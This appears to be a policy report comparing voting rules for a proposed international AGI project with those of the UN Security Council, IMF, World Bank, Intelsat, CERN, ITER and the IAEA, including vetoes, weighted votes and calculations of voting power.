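# Voting Rules for an International AGI Project: Alternatives to the Security Council Veto

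## The Security Council veto and what a voting rule must settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Some researchers have proposed that several governments build it together through a project with a treaty, a budget and a governing board. The founding members, the states that sign the original treaty, would have to agree on decision rights, which are the formal powers to approve, block, stop or amend what the project does. The best-known model for sharing such powers among unequal states is the United Nations Security Council, where any one of five countries can block a decision alone, a power called a veto. Other international bodies weight votes by money or use, give every state one vote, reserve seats for the most advanced states, or require a proposal to pass two separate counts.

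The board of an AGI project would face very different kinds of decisions. It would approve training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, and might have to stop one already under way. Once a model existed, the board would decide whether to deploy it and for whom. It would also decide whether to release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone with a copy can run the model without the project's permission. The board would have to settle the values that developers train the model to follow, including whose instructions it obeys when the founding governments disagree. It would also handle ordinary business such as budgets, new members and changes to the treaty. A government might accept being outvoted on next year's budget but not on the values of a model that its own civil service or army will use.

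### The rule in the UN Charter

The Security Council has fifteen members with one vote each. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires nine votes for any decision. Unless the decision is procedural, those nine must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members" (quoted in the United Nations' *Voting System*). A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully.

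Under a literal reading of the article, a permanent member's abstention would defeat a proposal. But *Voting Power in the UN Security Council* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2014) recounts that the Council has not treated a declared abstention as a veto since 1946, and that it extended this reading to non-participation in 1947 and to absence in 1950. In practice, a proposal therefore passes if at least nine members vote for it and no permanent member votes against it. Any seven of the ten elected members can also block a proposal together by withholding support, since that leaves at most eight votes in favour.

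Article 108 requires two-thirds of the General Assembly to adopt an amendment and two-thirds of UN members to ratify it, including all five permanent members, so each of the five can block any amendment that would weaken its veto. In 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen and to raise the required votes from seven to nine. That change took effect in 1965 and did not change the permanent members' privileges.

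The United Nations explains the veto by saying that the Charter's drafters expected the five powers, given their part in founding the organisation, to keep an important role in maintaining peace. The Council could also order binding action, and the United States would not let an untried organisation send American troops to fight without American consent. The New World Encyclopedia's *United Nations Security Council* reports that the Soviet delegation argued for a veto over even discussing a matter, while the British wanted states to lose the veto in disputes to which they were a party. At Yalta in February 1945, the three governments agreed on a veto over action but not over procedure. Australia tried and failed to narrow it further at the San Francisco conference.

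The threshold, the share of votes a proposal needs, was also negotiated. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, an article on Council voting, records that Ecuador asked for eight votes out of eleven and Egypt for nine. Smaller states wanted a high threshold so that the great powers could not act without them.

### What any voting rule has to choose

The Council's rule is one way to answer four questions: who votes, with what weight, at what threshold, and on which matters. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) add another option they call cameralism, which sorts states with similar interests into separate groups that must each approve a proposal. The Council comes close to this, because a substantive resolution needs the votes of nine of its fifteen members and, abstentions aside, of all five permanent members.

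Posner and Sykes describe the choice of voting threshold as a trade-off between decision costs and exploitation costs. *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review by the AI research organisation Forethought, quotes the core of their argument. A higher threshold raises decision costs because more states must agree, so bargaining takes longer and more proposals fail. It lowers exploitation costs, the expected harm to states from decisions imposed on them, because fewer states can be outvoted. If *D(k)* and *E(k)* are the decision and exploitation costs when *k* states must agree, the best threshold is the *k* that minimises *D(k) + E(k)*.

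The right voting threshold depends on who the members are and what they are deciding. States with similar interests have less to fear from one another, so Posner and Sykes predict lower thresholds among them. A project among close allies could probably use a lower threshold than one that included both the United States and China. Forethought cites a dataset of about 300 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, in which security bodies and smaller bodies were more likely to require unanimity. An AGI project might well be both a security body and a small one.

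Posner and Sykes think every existing voting system is unsatisfactory, and they blame the difficulty of designing a good one more than great-power politics. They suggest quadratic voting, in which a member can buy extra votes at a price that rises with the square of the number bought. A state that cared intensely about an issue could outweigh several that cared a little. They concede that quadratic voting may be too unfamiliar for any organisation to adopt soon.

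### How much power the veto gives

The Banzhaf index measures a member's voting power as its share of all the cases in which one member's change of vote would turn a winning coalition into a losing one. The power to act measures how easily a body can pass proposals, as the fraction of all possible coalitions that can pass one. Felsenthal and Machover calculate both for the Council, first taking Article 27 as written, so that each member either supports a proposal or does not.

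Fifteen members with two options each can form 2¹⁵ = 32,768 coalitions. A winning coalition contains all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones. The number of ways to choose four or more from ten is

210 + 252 + 210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 848.

A permanent member is critical in all 848 winning coalitions, because the proposal fails whenever it changes sides. An elected member is critical only when the coalition has exactly nine votes: the five permanent members, itself, and three of the other nine elected members. There are 84 ways to choose those three. The total for the Council is therefore (5 × 848) + (10 × 84) = 5,080 critical cases. A permanent member's share is 848/5,080, or about 16.7%, and an elected member's is 84/5,080, or about 1.65%.

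The Council's power to act, meaning the share of possible coalitions that can pass a proposal, is 848/32,768, or 2.6%. It is this low mostly because of the veto. If the Council kept the nine-vote threshold but dropped the veto, 9,949 coalitions could pass a proposal, or 30% of the total.

These figures describe the rule and do not forecast how often resolutions pass. They treat every combination of votes as equally likely, but diplomats negotiate texts before voting and often know the result in advance. The figures also depend on modelling assumptions. When Felsenthal and Machover let permanent members abstain, and assume that each is equally likely to vote yes, vote no or abstain, the power to act rises to 4%, and the Banzhaf shares become 10.4% for each permanent member and 4.8% for each elected member. The choice of index matters even more. Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power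 in Approval Voting Games*, puts the ratio of a permanent member's power to an elected member's at roughly 10 to 1 on the Banzhaf index, 100 to 1 on the Shapley-Shubik index and 2.5 to 1 on the Deegan-Packel index. Abe points out that critics and defenders of a rule can each pick the number that suits them. Whichever index is used, a permanent member can stop any substantive resolution by voting no.

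A treaty can give a state a veto without using the word. Felsenthal and Machover show that Article 27, read literally, is equivalent to giving each permanent member seven votes and each elected member one, with a threshold of 39. All five permanent members and four elected ones have exactly 39 votes, while four permanent members and all ten elected ones have only 38, so nothing can pass without every permanent member. Anyone reading a proposed AGI treaty would need to check its vote weights against its threshold in the same way, because a large vote share combined with a high threshold can let one state block decisions, as it does for the United States at the International Monetary Fund.

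### The case for copying it, and the case against

The best argument for the veto is that the states that matter most would not join a project without one. A state able to build AGI alone, or nearly so, gives up a great deal by entering a joint project, and it is unlikely to enter one that can overrule it on matters it regards as vital. The history of 1945 supports this argument, as does the case of the International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining. Forethought tentatively suggests that the United States is not a member because other members refused to weight the votes. Caro-Burnett (2022), in *Optimal voting rules for international organizations*, offers a formal version of the argument, in which a council with veto-holding permanent members can make sense for an organisation that has to sustain its own rules without an outside enforcer.

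A state may also want a veto because its alternative is to leave. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, published in The Loop, reports an analysis of founding treaties which found that veto rights and exit clauses act as substitutes, and that both are more common where the founders are unequal in power. In an AGI project, exit could be more dangerous than a veto, because a departing member might take trained staff or a copy of the weights.

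Some founders may not need a veto. O'Neill (1996) observed that a state gains little from its own veto if another permanent member reliably votes the way that state wants. A middle power allied to the United States might do better to trade its veto for access to the models or a share of the work.

The familiar objection to a veto is deadlock. Each additional veto-holder is one more government that can block a proposal alone, even for reasons unrelated to it. The other objection is that the list of veto-holders can become outdated. The five permanent members are the main victors of the Second World War, and no amendment has ever added or removed one. A list of leading AI states drawn up at the project's founding could be out of date within a few years, and under a rule like Article 108, the states on it could block any revision.

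### What happens when nobody agrees

Whether a veto makes a project more cautious depends on the default outcome, meaning what happens if the board reaches no decision. Suppose five founders each hold a veto, and each has an independent 80% chance of supporting a given proposal. All five will support it only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A proposal to deploy a model would therefore fail about two-thirds of the time, leaving the model undeployed. A proposal to halt a training run that looks dangerous would fail just as often, and the run would continue even though each founder was likely to want it stopped.

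The table sets out the likely defaults for the decisions an AGI project would face, where the treaty does not provide otherwise.

| Proposal | If it fails | Effect of one member's veto |
|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | No run | Restrains the project |
| Halt a training run | The run continues | Keeps the project going |
| Deploy a model | It stays undeployed | Restrains the project |
| Release the weights | They stay secret | Prevents a step that nobody can reverse |
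| Change the model's values | The old values stay | Protects whoever wrote the first version |
| Approve the budget | Spending stops, or last year's budget carries over | Starves the project, or freezes its size |
| Admit a member | Membership stays as it is | Protects the founders' shares |
| Amend the treaty | The old terms stay | Protects the founders' privileges |

Treaty drafters can change the default without changing anyone's voting rights. If approval for a training run lapsed every ninety days, the project would need a new vote to continue, and a founder could use its veto to stop the run, whereas before it could only block a decision to stop it. But the veto would bind only the joint project, so a member with a strong national programme might use it to slow the shared work while continuing its own.

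### The Baruch Plan

Soon after securing the Security Council veto, the United States tried to remove it from the enforcement of atomic energy controls. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing Washington on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) called for swift punishment of states that broke the agreement, but the Charter let any permanent member veto punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", Baruch told the Commission, adding that he was concerned with the veto only as it affected this problem. He reasoned that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, perhaps sooner, so a Council that failed to agree would in practice allow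 the state to finish it.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months and keep the veto over all atomic matters. The Commission adopted a report along American lines on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*, reported Gromyko's complaint that dropping great-power unanimity would undermine the Security Council and contradict the Charter. According to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), he said the veto proposals amounted to revising the Charter, which needed Soviet ratification.

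The two sides were closer on scope than this suggests. Gromyko accepted that the inspection bodies could decide by majority in appropriate cases, as Kihss also reported. The dispute was over punishment, the decision most likely to go against a great power. The International Atomic Energy Agency still refers serious breaches to the Security Council, where the veto applies.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the plan failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own, so the veto clause alone does not explain the failure. The reasons included mistrust, conflicting interests and the Soviet refusal to let America keep its bombs while the controls were being set up. Soviet papers support this view. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* notes that Stalin and Molotov followed the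 talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe also consider the veto "probably strategically worthless", since the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, whatever the Council's rules.

Zaidi and Dafoe find another veto in the plan, a "hidden U.S. veto" that Baruch did not offer to give up. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to a survey of its resources at the outset, while the United States would have surrendered little in the early stages and could have abandoned the process while losing little. The United States had this veto because it possessed the bombs and the plants, and no voting rule in the new Authority would have removed it. In an AGI project, whichever state housed the computers and held the weights would be in the same position.

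## Votes in proportion to stake: the IMF, the World Bank and Intelsat

Under weighted voting, members hold different numbers of votes, usually in proportion to how much they pay in or how much they use a service. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments short of foreign currency, and the World Bank, which lends for development, both use weighted voting. Intelsat, the consortium founded in 1964 to build a global satellite network, weighted votes by use. The United States has had a veto at the IMF and the World Bank, and had one in Intelsat's early years, because its share of the votes was large and the threshold for approval was high, although none of the treaties names it as a veto-holder.

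### How the IMF builds its votes

Each of the Fund's 191 members has a quota expressed in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), a unit whose value depends on a basket of five currencies. The quota determines how much a member must contribute and how much it can ordinarily borrow. It also affects voting power, because every member receives the same number of basic votes plus one vote for each SDR 100,000 of quota. According to the IMF, a 2008 reform fixed basic votes at 5.502% of the total, which now comes to about 1,450 for each member. Basic votes make up nearly all of Nauru's 1,480 votes but very few of those held by the United States, which has another 829,942 from its quota of SDR 82,994.2 million.

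A formula guides the size of quotas. It calculates each member's share as

(0.50*Y* + 0.30*O* + 0.15*V* + 0.05*R*)^0.95,

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. *Y* is the member's share of world GDP, with 60% of the weight on market exchange rates and 40% on rates adjusted for local prices. *O* measures openness, through payments to and from other countries, *V* measures how much trade receipts and capital flows vary, and *R* measures official reserves. The exponent narrows the gaps slightly: a country whose raw share is 100 times another's ends up with about 79 times as much.

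The IMF's quota formula is not binding. Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, notes that actual quota shares still differ substantially from calculated ones. Governments negotiate the difference, and a member can refuse any change to its own quota.

### A veto made from a share and a threshold

Most IMF decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast. The Fund's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, requires 70% for some financial matters, such as the rate charged on loans, and 85% for the most important ones, including any change in quotas (IMF, 2023).

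The United States has 16.49% of the votes. The other 190 members together have 83.51%, so they cannot reach 85% without it. In general, a member has a veto if its share is larger than 100% minus the threshold, so an 85% threshold gives a veto to any member with more than 15%. Japan has the second-largest share, at 6.14%.

Smaller members can still block a decision together. Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Italy have a combined 16.39% of the votes, enough to block a decision that needs 85%, while China, India, Russia and Brazil fall short with 13.52%. At the 70% threshold, blocking takes more than 30%, so even the United States needs partners. With Japan, Germany and France, it would have about 32%.

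The World Bank has a similar rule. Amending its Articles takes three-fifths of the members and 85% of the votes, of which the United States holds between 15% and 16%. Members raised the threshold from 80% to 85% in 1989, when the American share was slipping below 20%, so the United States kept its veto. A state that expects its share to shrink can therefore protect its veto by asking for a higher threshold.

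The United States cannot alone veto a capital increase at the Bank, which needs three-quarters of the votes, but its support still matters. AFP's *World Bank shareholders approve $13 bln capital increase* (2018) describes an increase that followed three years of negotiation and American backing for a package of reforms. China and other large emerging economies gained voting power. In return, the Bank curbed lending to higher-income borrowers such as China and charged them more.

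### What the threshold does to voting power

Petróczy looked for the threshold at which each IMF member's voting power would best match its share of the votes. Petróczy measured power with the Banzhaf index, which is based on how often a member's vote would change the outcome, and calculated it for all 191 countries on the Board of Governors, the Fund's highest body, at thresholds from 50% to 87%. The 2¹⁹¹ possible coalitions are too many to list, so Petróczy used software that represents them compactly. The table gives some of the results.

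| Member | Banzhaf index at 50% | Banzhaf index at 85% | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.26% | 2.90% | 16.49% |
| Japan | 5.54% | 2.90% | 6.14% |
| China | 5.49% | 2.90% | 6.08% |
| Germany | 4.84% | 2.90% | 5.31% |
| India | 2.43% | 2.73% | 2.63% |
| Brazil | 2.05% | 2.58% | 2.22% |
| Nauru | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.03% |

At a 50% threshold, the United States has more power than its share of the votes suggests. When coalitions form at random, the many small members tend to split fairly evenly, so one very large bloc often decides the result.

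Petróczy then measured the gap between votes and power in several ways. The gap is smallest at a threshold of 58% by most measures, and at 59% by the sum of absolute differences. At 58%, the United States has a power index of 16.93%, close to its share of the votes, and no country's power differs from its vote share by more than about 3%. A formula that Ruff proposed in 2009 gives a similar best threshold for the IMF, 60.91%. The formula adds one to the square root of the sum of the squared vote shares, then halves the result.

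Raising the threshold to get the better match also makes proposals harder to pass. At a simple majority, about half of all possible coalitions can approve a proposal. This share, called the power to act, falls to 26.16% at a threshold of 58% and to 23.28% at 59%. Both are still far above the Security Council's 2.6%.

The American index falls to 2.90% at the 85% threshold, even though the United States has a veto there. A smaller example helps explain why. Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide (2025), in *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes*, describe a body whose three members have 4, 2 and 1 votes. With a threshold of 4, the largest member decides everything. The table extends their example to higher thresholds.

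| Votes needed | Index, member with 4 | Index, member with 2 | Index, member with 1 | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 37.5% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 7 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 12.5% |

The largest member can block a proposal in every row, because the other two have only 3 votes between them. Its index falls because the others become able to block too, and the index divides a fixed 100% among all three. The same thing happens at the IMF. A coalition with 86% of the votes is only one percentage point above the 85% threshold, so any member with more than 1% can defeat the proposal by leaving. The United States is critical in every winning coalition, but Japan, China and Germany are critical in nearly all of them.

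The Banzhaf index is therefore a poor guide for a founding state that mainly wants to avoid being overruled. That state should compare its share of the votes with 100% minus the threshold. The United States would lose its veto at the 58% threshold Petróczy prefers, because the other members hold 83.51% of the votes. The United States can block that change, because it would require an amendment to the Articles.

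As with the Security Council, the figures depend heavily on the choice of index. Petróczy gives the example of one voter with 20% of the votes and 200 small voters who share the rest equally. The large voter's power is 97.74% on the Banzhaf index and 24.88% on the Shapley-Shubik index, which depends on the order in which members join a coalition. Petróczy prefers Banzhaf because Leech had found that Shapley-Shubik understates the influence of the largest member in bodies like this. Neither figure accounts for governments that regularly vote together, as European states often do.

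### Whether votes follow economic change

In principle, weighted votes should adjust as economies grow and shrink, but at the IMF the members that stand to lose from an adjustment must agree to it.

In December 2010 the IMF's Board of Governors approved a reform that would double total quotas and shift shares towards emerging economies. The reform amended the Articles, so it needed acceptance by members with 85% of the votes. The United States had 16.75% at the time, enough to block the amendment alone, and Congress did not approve the reform until December 2015. The amendment took effect on 26 January 2016, according to the IMF. The IMF had called the change a "major realignment", but the American share is still 16.49%, above the 15% needed for a veto.

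The following review ended in 2020 with no increase. In the sixteenth, the Board of Governors voted in December 2023 to raise every member's quota by 50%. This would leave quota shares unchanged, but even so it has stalled. The IMF (2025) explains that no increase takes effect until members with 85% of total quotas consent in writing. The United States has 17.42% of quotas, so the increase cannot take effect without its consent.

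Members originally had until 15 November 2024 to consent to the quota increases. The IMF's Executive Board has extended the deadline repeatedly, including to 15 May 2026 (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2025) and then to November 2026 (Ethiopian Business Review, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*). The IMF page on the United States, updated with July 2026 forecasts, still showed the old American quota.

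Developing countries object to both the delay and the formula. T20 Brasil's *Reimagining the IMF*, written for a network of think tanks that advises the G20, argues that the formula gives rich countries larger quotas and so limits poorer countries' voice. Smaller quotas also limit how much poorer countries can borrow in an emergency, although they are more likely to need the money. In April 2026 the Group of Twenty-Four, which represents developing countries at the Fund, called for the timely completion of the sixteenth review.

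Creditors argue that the states with the most votes are also liable for the most money. Petróczy cites Rapkin and Strand's finding that developing countries often look over-represented by the Fund's usual economic measures, even though their influence is small. American officials also see little urgency. In October 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Fund had sufficient resources and that the United States remained committed to a quota-based institution (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*, 2026).

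Context.ph reports that members have acknowledged the need to realign shares while protecting the poorest, and that the governors asked for possible approaches, including a new formula, by June 2025. But any realignment would again need 85% of the votes. Rapkin and Strand proposed a double majority instead, which would require a majority of member states as well as a majority of weighted votes. That would give poorer countries more power to block decisions, but would not by itself make the weights easier to change.

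### Intelsat's opening shares

Intelsat tied votes to expected use of its satellites. Its founders estimated use from international telephone traffic and also counted long-distance domestic calls, such as those between the American mainland and Hawaii, which raised the American share. Each member's share of the costs equaled its share of the votes. A committee of the larger members and groups of smaller ones governed the system. Comsat, an American company set up under a 1962 law, managed it.

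Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the initial American share as 60.1% and the guaranteed minimum as 50.5%. These figures are inconsistent. The founders limited all later members to a combined 17% and agreed to reduce their own shares proportionally to make room. The American share could therefore fall to 83% of its initial level, or 49.9%, which is below the stated minimum.

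The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reproduces the 1964 agreement, and its annex gives the United States a 61.0% share. With that figure, the nineteen shares in the annex add up to exactly 100%. Diluting 61.0% by 17% leaves 50.6%, close to the minimum that Forethought reports, so 60.1% is probably 61.0% with two digits swapped.

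The difference of less than one percentage point matters because ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes cast. With more than 50% of the votes, the United States could pass these decisions alone as well as block them, provided enough other members attended for a quorum. The quorum was the largest member's votes plus at least 8.5 from others.

Fourteen kinds of decision needed more support, including those on the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and launches. The votes in favour had to exceed those of the largest member by at least 12.5. The United States had 61 votes, so the threshold was 73.5 out of 100. The other members had 39 votes between them, so the United States had a veto, but it also needed 12.5 votes from its partners to pass a decision.

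The European members had 30.5 votes and could block these decisions if they stayed together, because Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them. But after sixty days without agreement, the required margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5 for the choice of satellite for the first global system, and for the budgets, contracts and launches needed to build it. The United States could then go ahead with Canada, Australia and Japan alone. As new members joined, those three countries' combined share could fall to about 7.1, and the United States would then need at least one more partner. Forethought reports that the committee made most decisions unanimously, though members negotiated knowing who could outvote whom.

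Under the sixty-day rule, disagreement could delay a decision only until the deadline, after which a smaller coalition could act. An AGI project could use the same rule for votes to halt a training run, with the threshold falling as time passed. Using it for votes to release a model's weights would be riskier, because an opponent could no longer prevent an irreversible step by holding out.

### Quick terms in return for renegotiation

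The United States wanted to set up Intelsat quickly. It was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and it wanted to choose a system that would reach developing countries. According to Forethought, the United States avoided negotiating through the UN, partly because it expected developing countries to demand one vote per state. It negotiated with a small group of allies instead, and insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight to Europe.

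European governments could not build a rival system, but they expected the American lead to shrink. They accepted American control under interim terms in return for an American promise to renegotiate. The 1964 agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and a conference within three months of the report. The new terms had to give every member a chance to help shape general policy.

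The United States kept its promise, but it benefited from delay, because it kept its majority under Intelsat's interim agreement until a replacement took effect. Members had aimed to have the replacement in force by January 1970. They agreed a text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973.

The replacement, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation* (1971), created an assembly in which each state had one vote and a board of governors with votes weighted by use. It capped each governor at 40% of the votes and divided any excess equally among the others. A substantive proposal could pass with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the weighted votes, or all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes.

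This second way of passing a proposal removed the American veto. With 40% of the weighted votes, the United States could stop its opponents from reaching two-thirds. But on a board of twenty, any seventeen governors could overrule it, so it needed three allies to block a decision.

Intelsat linked investment shares and votes to each member's use of its satellites, so voting power could shift without a new treaty or the largest member's consent. Members paid in proportion to use, so those that gained votes also paid more. An AGI project could base votes on how much each member uses the project's models or how much computing power it contributes, though the latter would favour the states that already had the most computing power.

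The 1964 bargain worked because both sides expected American dominance to fade. Forethought points out that the United States might be less willing to make a similar bargain over AGI if it expected its lead to grow. Its partners would also have more to lose by waiting for new rules, because Intelsat could replace its first satellites after its rules changed in 1973, but an AGI project could not recall model weights that had already been released.

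## Equal votes and reserved seats: CERN, ITER and the IAEA

Expensive international projects do not always tie votes to money. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gives each member state one vote, although Germany pays about 120 times as much as Estonia. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, weights votes by contribution but requires unanimity for the most important decisions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, reserves seats on its board for states with advanced nuclear technology and gives each seat one vote.

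### How CERN's members vote

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) lets each state send up to two delegates to the governing Council, with one vote between them. According to Chatham House, a British policy institute, one delegate represents the government and the other the country's scientific interests. The threshold depends on the decision:

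| Decision | Support needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary business | Simple majority of members present and voting |
| Annual budget | Two-thirds of members present and voting |
| New research programme, choice of Director-General, scale of contributions, expulsion of a member | Two-thirds of all members |
| New member, amendment to the Convention | All members |

The Council can also ask for consensus on major decisions, meaning that no state objects. CERN (2023) gives the admission of associate members as an example.

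Contributions to CERN are based on net national income, averaged over three years. CERN lists 25 member states for 2026. Germany pays the most, 20.4% of the 1.23 billion Swiss franc total, followed by the United Kingdom with 15.1% and France with 13.0%. The thirteen smallest payers together provide 12.5% of the money, yet they could win an ordinary vote against everyone else. The seventeen smallest provide 22.7% and could pass a budget.

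CERN has added a second count to prevent this. Before the Council votes on the budget, its Finance Committee makes a recommendation, which must pass a double majority (CERN, 2022). Two-thirds of the states voting must support it, and so must states that pay 70% of the contributions of those present and 51% of all contributions. An abstention counts as a vote against in the 70% test. With every member present, Germany could not block a recommendation alone, but could with the United Kingdom, France or Italy. The six largest payers provide just over 70% of contributions, so they could meet the financial test by themselves but would still need eleven more states.

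The financial count was not part of CERN's original agreement. An early draft resolution proposed it so that financial decisions would have enough support from the states paying for them. The later *Draft Council Resolution on an Additional Double Majority Procedure* extended it to more decisions, citing the expected growth in membership. It was meant to last until CERN finished building the Large Hadron Collider, but a version is still in force.

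Formally, the count can only delay a decision. If the Finance Committee twice declines to recommend a proposal, the Council may vote on it anyway, with one vote per state. The later draft resolution noted that the Council had never contradicted the committee and that it should keep to this practice.

### Why large payers accept equal votes

Germany risks less under this system than one might expect from the vote counts. Members can opt out of programmes outside CERN's basic programme and pay nothing towards them. The Council can also cap the share of a programme's cost that any one state pays, and once it has set a cap, any participating state can veto a change. Large projects need the main funders' agreement in any case, because a vote to build one would achieve little without their money. The European Physical Society reports that CERN's management is discussing a funding plan for its proposed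 next collider with governments, so that the Council can decide by 2028 whether to build it.

The Convention also limits what a state can lose by being outvoted. CERN does no military work and must publish its results or make them generally available, so a state that loses a vote on which experiment to run can still read the findings. Members do not have to share information they consider sensitive for their security. A member can also leave at the end of the financial year after it gives notice, subject to any minimum period it has accepted for a programme. Most members are European democracies with similar scientific aims, and none of the founders could have afforded research on this scale alone.

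An AGI project would lack most of these conditions. Its most valuable product would be model weights, which the members would probably keep secret, and a vote could decide who could use them. The models would have military uses even if the treaty prohibited them. The United States could also pursue AGI without partners, whereas no founding member of CERN could have built a large accelerator alone. Similarity is the easiest condition to meet, because the founders could invite only close allies, but even allies might disagree about whose instructions a model should follow.

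Freedom to leave would be harder to arrange for an AGI project than for CERN. A state leaving CERN cannot take the accelerator with it, and the published physics is already available to everyone. A state leaving an AGI project might want a copy of the weights as the return on its investment. Without one, it would lose far more by leaving than a CERN member does, which would make equal votes riskier to accept. But giving a copy to each departing state would spread the weights further.

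### ITER's weighted votes

ITER is a better test of whether rivals can run a project together. Its seven members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European atomic energy community through which the EU takes part. ITER's *Governance* shows that all seven attended the November 2025 Council meeting, more than three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. CERN suspended Russia's observer status within weeks of the invasion.

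The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) requires unanimity on the total budget, cost shares, the Director-General, new members and amendments to the treaty. The voting weights also need unanimous approval. On other matters, including annual budgets and senior appointments, members try to reach consensus and use weighted votes if they fail. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) gives the weights that the negotiators had drafted:

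| Member | Construction: share of cost | Construction: votes | Operation: share of cost | Operation: votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom | 5/11 (45.5%) | 3 of 9 | 34% | 6 of 20 |
| Japan, United States | 1/11 (9.1%) each | 1 each | 13% each | 3 each |
| China, India, Russia, South Korea | 1/11 (9.1%) each | 1 each | 10% each | 2 each |
| Needed to pass | | 6 votes | | 11 votes from at least 4 members |

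During ITER's construction, Euratom pays nearly half the cost but has only a third of the votes. It can block a decision with one ally, but the other six members can outvote it if united. The United States, China and Russia cannot block a decision even together, because the other four members have exactly the six votes needed. Once the reactor is operating, decisions will need the support of four members, so Euratom, Japan and the United States will not be able to decide matters by themselves, although they will have 12 of the 20 votes.

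Seven members can form 2⁷ = 128 coalitions. Under the construction rule, 42 winning coalitions contain Euratom and at least three others, and one consists of the other six members. ITER's power to act is therefore 43/128, or 34%, compared with 2.6% at the Security Council. On matters that need unanimity, it is 1/128, or 0.8%. Rivals have accepted being outvoted on how ITER is run, but each kept a veto over the project's cost, membership and basic terms.

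The host, Euratom, also has power over nuclear safety and licensing. ITER must obey French law on both, and decisions about them need Euratom's agreement. The country that housed an AGI project's data centres could have a similar power, because its regulators could restrict or shut down the computers.

By December 2003, talks on where to build ITER had reached a stand-off between a French site and a Japanese one, which lasted until June 2005. To secure the French site, Europe gave Japan extra staff posts and about a tenth of the construction work, taken from Europe's share. It also promised to support a Japanese Director-General and to help pay for fusion research in Japan. A state that gives up hosting an AGI project could ask for similar compensation, such as senior posts or a second data centre on its territory.

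### What ITER's delays show

When the members signed the agreement in 2006, CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement* reported that ITER was expected to start operating in 2016 and cost €5 billion to build. In 2016 the Council set December 2025 as the target for producing the first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place. A plan presented in 2024 moved the start of research to 2034.

Unanimity may have contributed to ITER's delays, since any member could hold up an increase in the total budget. But the way members contribute could have caused delays under any voting rule. They supply more than 80% of construction resources in kind, as parts and staff, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that they still contribute little money directly. The negotiators divided the parts into about 90 packages, and if one member delivers a part late, the others may have to wait. ITER also had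 to repair defective components, and its reactor is the first of its kind, both of which may have added to the delays.

ITER's recent performance also makes it hard to blame the voting rule alone. In November 2025, ITER reported that its schedule and cost indices had stayed above 1.0, meaning on or ahead of plan, for two years, although its members had not changed the treaty's voting rules. However, the indices measure progress against the 2024 plan, which already included the earlier delays. Isolating the voting rule's effect would require a record of which decisions reluctant members delayed, and for how long.

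In-kind contributions would create informal vetoes in an AGI project too. If one member supplied the chips and another the electricity, either could stop a training run by withholding its contribution, whatever the treaty's voting rules. Members would have less of this power if they contributed cash instead, or if the project kept stockpiles and had second suppliers.

ITER also makes it hard to leave. Members other than the host could withdraw only after the agreement had been in force for ten years, and a member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost. Euratom, as host, cannot withdraw at all. In return, every member gets access to the technology. A member that develops an invention for ITER must license it free of charge to the others for publicly funded fusion research. This access makes losing a vote easier to accept, but governments may be less willing to share an AGI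 model with their rivals on those terms.

### The IAEA's reserved seats

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy including the production of source materials", such as uranium. If any of eight world regions has no state among those ten, the Board adds the most advanced state from that region. In practice, this produces 13 reserved seats. The General Conference, in which every IAEA member has a vote, elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, with seats divided among the regions.

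A reserved seat guarantees a state membership of the IAEA Board of Governors but no extra votes and no veto. The Board needs two-thirds of the votes cast to set the budget or appoint the Director General. Most other decisions, including a finding that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, need only a simple majority of those voting for or against.

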